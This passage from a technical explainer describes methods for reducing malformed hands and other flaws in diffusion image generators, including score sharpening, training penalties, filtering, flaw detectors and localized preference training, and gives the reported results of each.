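If the smoothed score is 0 at 1.5, 90 at 1.6 and 110 at 1.7, the sharpened score at 1.6 is 3 × 90 − 0 − 110 = 160, a much stronger push towards the cluster at 2. Where the score follows a straight line, the formula leaves it unchanged.

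For pictures, the method estimates the Laplacian, the sum of the second derivatives over all pixels, by randomly raising or lowering the value of every pixel slightly. Chandran and colleagues applied the correction to about 200 of 1,000 steps. Each corrected step used three random patterns, and each pattern required two extra runs of the network, so a picture took about 2.2 times as much computation as usual.

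The correction reduced the number of samples in the gaps from 250 to 28 out of 100,000 for single numbers, and from 1,627 to 365 for points on a grid. The results for shapes were weaker.

| Generated picture | Ordinary sampling | Sharpened |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated shape | 6.0% | 2.1% |
| Unknown shape | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Blank | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| Good | 92.1% | 92.0% |

Sharpening moved samples out of the gap, but often not to a valid picture, so the share of good pictures did not rise. Blank pictures are easier to notice than repeated shapes, which may be useful. But drawing two ordinary pictures would take less computation and produce at least one good picture 99.4 percent of the time. Since a simple program can recognise valid shapes, a filter is the better remedy here. Chandran and colleagues did not test their method on hands.

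*Dynamic Guidance*, a related method, uses a classifier to decide where to sharpen. According to *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025), this pushes samples away from pictures that mix two kinds of shape. Bhosale and colleagues argue that the method reduces variety. They cite its published results on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, where its pictures scored 0.75 out of 1 for resembling real ones but only 0.23 for covering their variety.

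### Teaching the network a sharper score

Bhosale and colleagues' own method, variance-guided score modulation, acts during training. It adds a penalty for a score that changes too little from one picture to a slightly different one:

penalty = 1 / (‖J‖² + η).

Here ‖J‖ measures how quickly the score changes, and η is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A flat score has a small ‖J‖, so its penalty is large. Calculating J exactly would take too long for images, so the method estimates it from the uncertainty the network learns to predict at each step. The penalty is heaviest at low noise levels, near the end of denoising.

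The table gives the percentage of generated pictures that broke the rules of their training data. The latent models work on compressed pictures, as most large generators do, and the pixel models do not.

| Data and model | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes, pixel model | 29.5 | 3.0 |
| Chess positions, pixel model | 71.0 | 56.0 |
| Hands, pixel model | 23.3 | 5.2 |
| Hands, latent model | 19.7 | 16.5 |
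| Hands, latent model with text | 29.5 | 21.2 |

Hands improved greatly in the pixel model but much less in the latent ones. In a separate comparison in the same paper, the figure for a pixel model was 11 percent without the penalty and 5 percent with it. The size of the benefit therefore depends heavily on the baseline.

The theory also gives weaker evidence that the penalty works than the experiments do. Bhosale and colleagues prove a minimum for the probability that a model gives to impossible pictures, and this minimum falls when the score can change more quickly. A lower minimum allows fewer impossible pictures but does not guarantee that there will be fewer.

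Fu and colleagues changed the training differently, teaching their model to produce each hand together with a mask, a plain outline that marks where the hand is. With 100 DDIM sampling steps, this reduced wrong finger counts from 14.6 to 10.5 percent and uncountable hands from 10.6 to 2.3 percent. The new model trained for 120,000 steps instead of 80,000, which may explain part of the gain. Its pictures also matched real photographs less closely, as measured by FID.

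Filtering can also improve the training data. Bhosale and colleagues generated pictures of playing cards, discarded the invalid ones, added the rest to the training set and trained a new model. After six rounds, the share of invalid cards had fallen from 8 to 1.1 percent. Without a filter, training on generated pictures can make errors more common. In Aithal and colleagues' shapes experiment, each generation of models was trained only on the previous one's output, and the share of impossible pictures grew each time.

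### Whether the small models explain the large ones

Unlike these models, large generators follow text prompts, learn from pictures in which hands hold objects or disappear into pockets, and have far more training data. More data reduced mode interpolation in the number experiments, so the effect could be weaker in large models.

Fu and colleagues made the most direct comparison between a small model and a large image generator. They gave Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium ten prompts for a single hand on a simple background and generated 5,050 pictures. The training data could include hands with hidden fingers, so they counted only hands with six or more fingers as errors. Changing the number of steps and the type of solver had much the same effects as in their small model, which supports using small models to study samplers. But all the solvers were deterministic, so the comparison does not test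 whether adding noise would help a large generator. It also does not establish that the large generator's extra fingers come from gaps between clusters.

The available studies give no clear rate of malformed hands for the leading generators of late 2026. In *When Composition Doesn't Add Up*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had people inspect 600 pictures by Midjourney, Imagen and FLUX. Most participants found no defect in 18 of the roughly 300 pictures of people and hands (about 6 percent), compared with 136 of the roughly 300 pictures of objects and scenes. The prompts were deliberately complex, and a defect could be anywhere in the picture, so the share of pictures with malformed hands was below 94 percent by an unknown amount.

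*Where, What, Why, and Importance* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger collection of pictures from four recent open generators, including FLUX.2. It reports at least one visual flaw in 58.6 percent of 30,096 pictures, a figure that again includes garbled text, distorted objects and other errors besides hands. Hands do seem to be the most common problem in pictures of people. *ArtifactLens* (2026) lists the labels in several collections of such flaws. Abnormal hands have a share of 63 percent in one, and severe hand errors have a share of 60 percent in another. Malformed hands were therefore still a problem in 2026, at least in complex scenes.

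### Finding and redrawing the damaged part

Discarding a whole picture is wasteful when many parts of it can go wrong. Suppose a picture has five such parts, and each independently comes out right 60 percent of the time. Only 8 percent of pictures are entirely right, so even a perfect filter goes through about 13 pictures on average to find one. If a program can find each faulty part and redraw it separately, each part needs only about 1.7 attempts on average.

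General vision-language models are unreliable at detecting these flaws. *SalArt-VQA* (2026) tested 20 of them on pictures with conspicuous flaws, and 16 detected a flaw less than half the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro detected one in 99.4 percent of the pictures, but correctly answered all four questions about the flaw, including where it was, for only 53.3 percent.

A model can also report flaws that are not there. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Pro reported a visual flaw in 92 percent of the pictures in which human annotators found none, and GPT-5.4 did so in 88 percent. Used as a filter, either model would have rejected most good pictures.

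Zhang and colleagues trained a smaller model to draw a box around each defect, describe it and rate its importance. The table gives its results for visual flaws. The box score runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed and unnecessary boxes. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the annotators' box is at least half of the area the two boxes cover together.

| Detector | Flawless pictures wrongly flagged | Box score |
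|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.035 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92% | 0.200 |
| Trained detector | 44% | 0.263 |
| Second group of people | 23% | 0.278 |

The low human score means that people often disagree about where a flaw is, or whether there is one. A detector trained on their labels therefore cannot be much more consistent than they are. Counting fingers on a single clear hand is a much better-defined task.

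To repair pictures, Zhang and colleagues gave the trained detector's boxes and descriptions to GPT-Image-1.5, an image editor. The number of detected defects fell by 37.55 percent. The same detector guided the repairs and counted the defects, so this figure probably overstates the improvement. In a blind comparison with edits based on the caption alone, people preferred the guided edits in 10.3 percent of cases and the caption-only edits in 2.8 percent, and saw no difference in the remaining 87 percent. Guidance evidently helps, but in most pictures it adds little to what a capable editor does with the caption alone.

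Detectors can also supply rewards for training. Zhang and colleagues gave each picture an overall quality score and subtracted a penalty inside each box marking a flaw. For a visual flaw with an importance of 80 out of 100, the penalty was 0.4 standard deviations of the scores for that prompt. Unlike a single score for the whole picture, the penalty indicates which part was wrong. After this training, FLUX.1 improved slightly on all five quality measures, by 2.4 percent on average, though none of them counts malformed hands.

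Training a detector requires many examples of flaws with known locations. *See and Fix the Flaws* describes a system that creates these examples by duplicating, removing, distorting or fusing parts of real photographs. Its developers trained a general vision-language model on 1,000 of the altered pictures, but the model was at most 58.6 percent accurate at recognising whether other pictures contained flaws, so a small set of such examples is not enough.

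Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences*, take pictures of people with sound anatomy and damage one part of each, such as a hand, leaving the rest nearly unchanged. They then train the generator on more than 10,000 pairs of original and damaged pictures to prefer the originals, with extra weight on the damaged region. In ordinary preference pairs, one picture may be preferred for its colours or composition, which teaches the generator little about hands.

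The method reduced anatomical errors in both FLUX.1 and SDXL without adding computation during image generation. Li and colleagues measured this on 500 prompts using Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, whose ratings matched human ratings in 82 percent of cases. At that level of agreement, a small measured difference between two generators could easily come from the judge's errors rather than a real difference in the hands.
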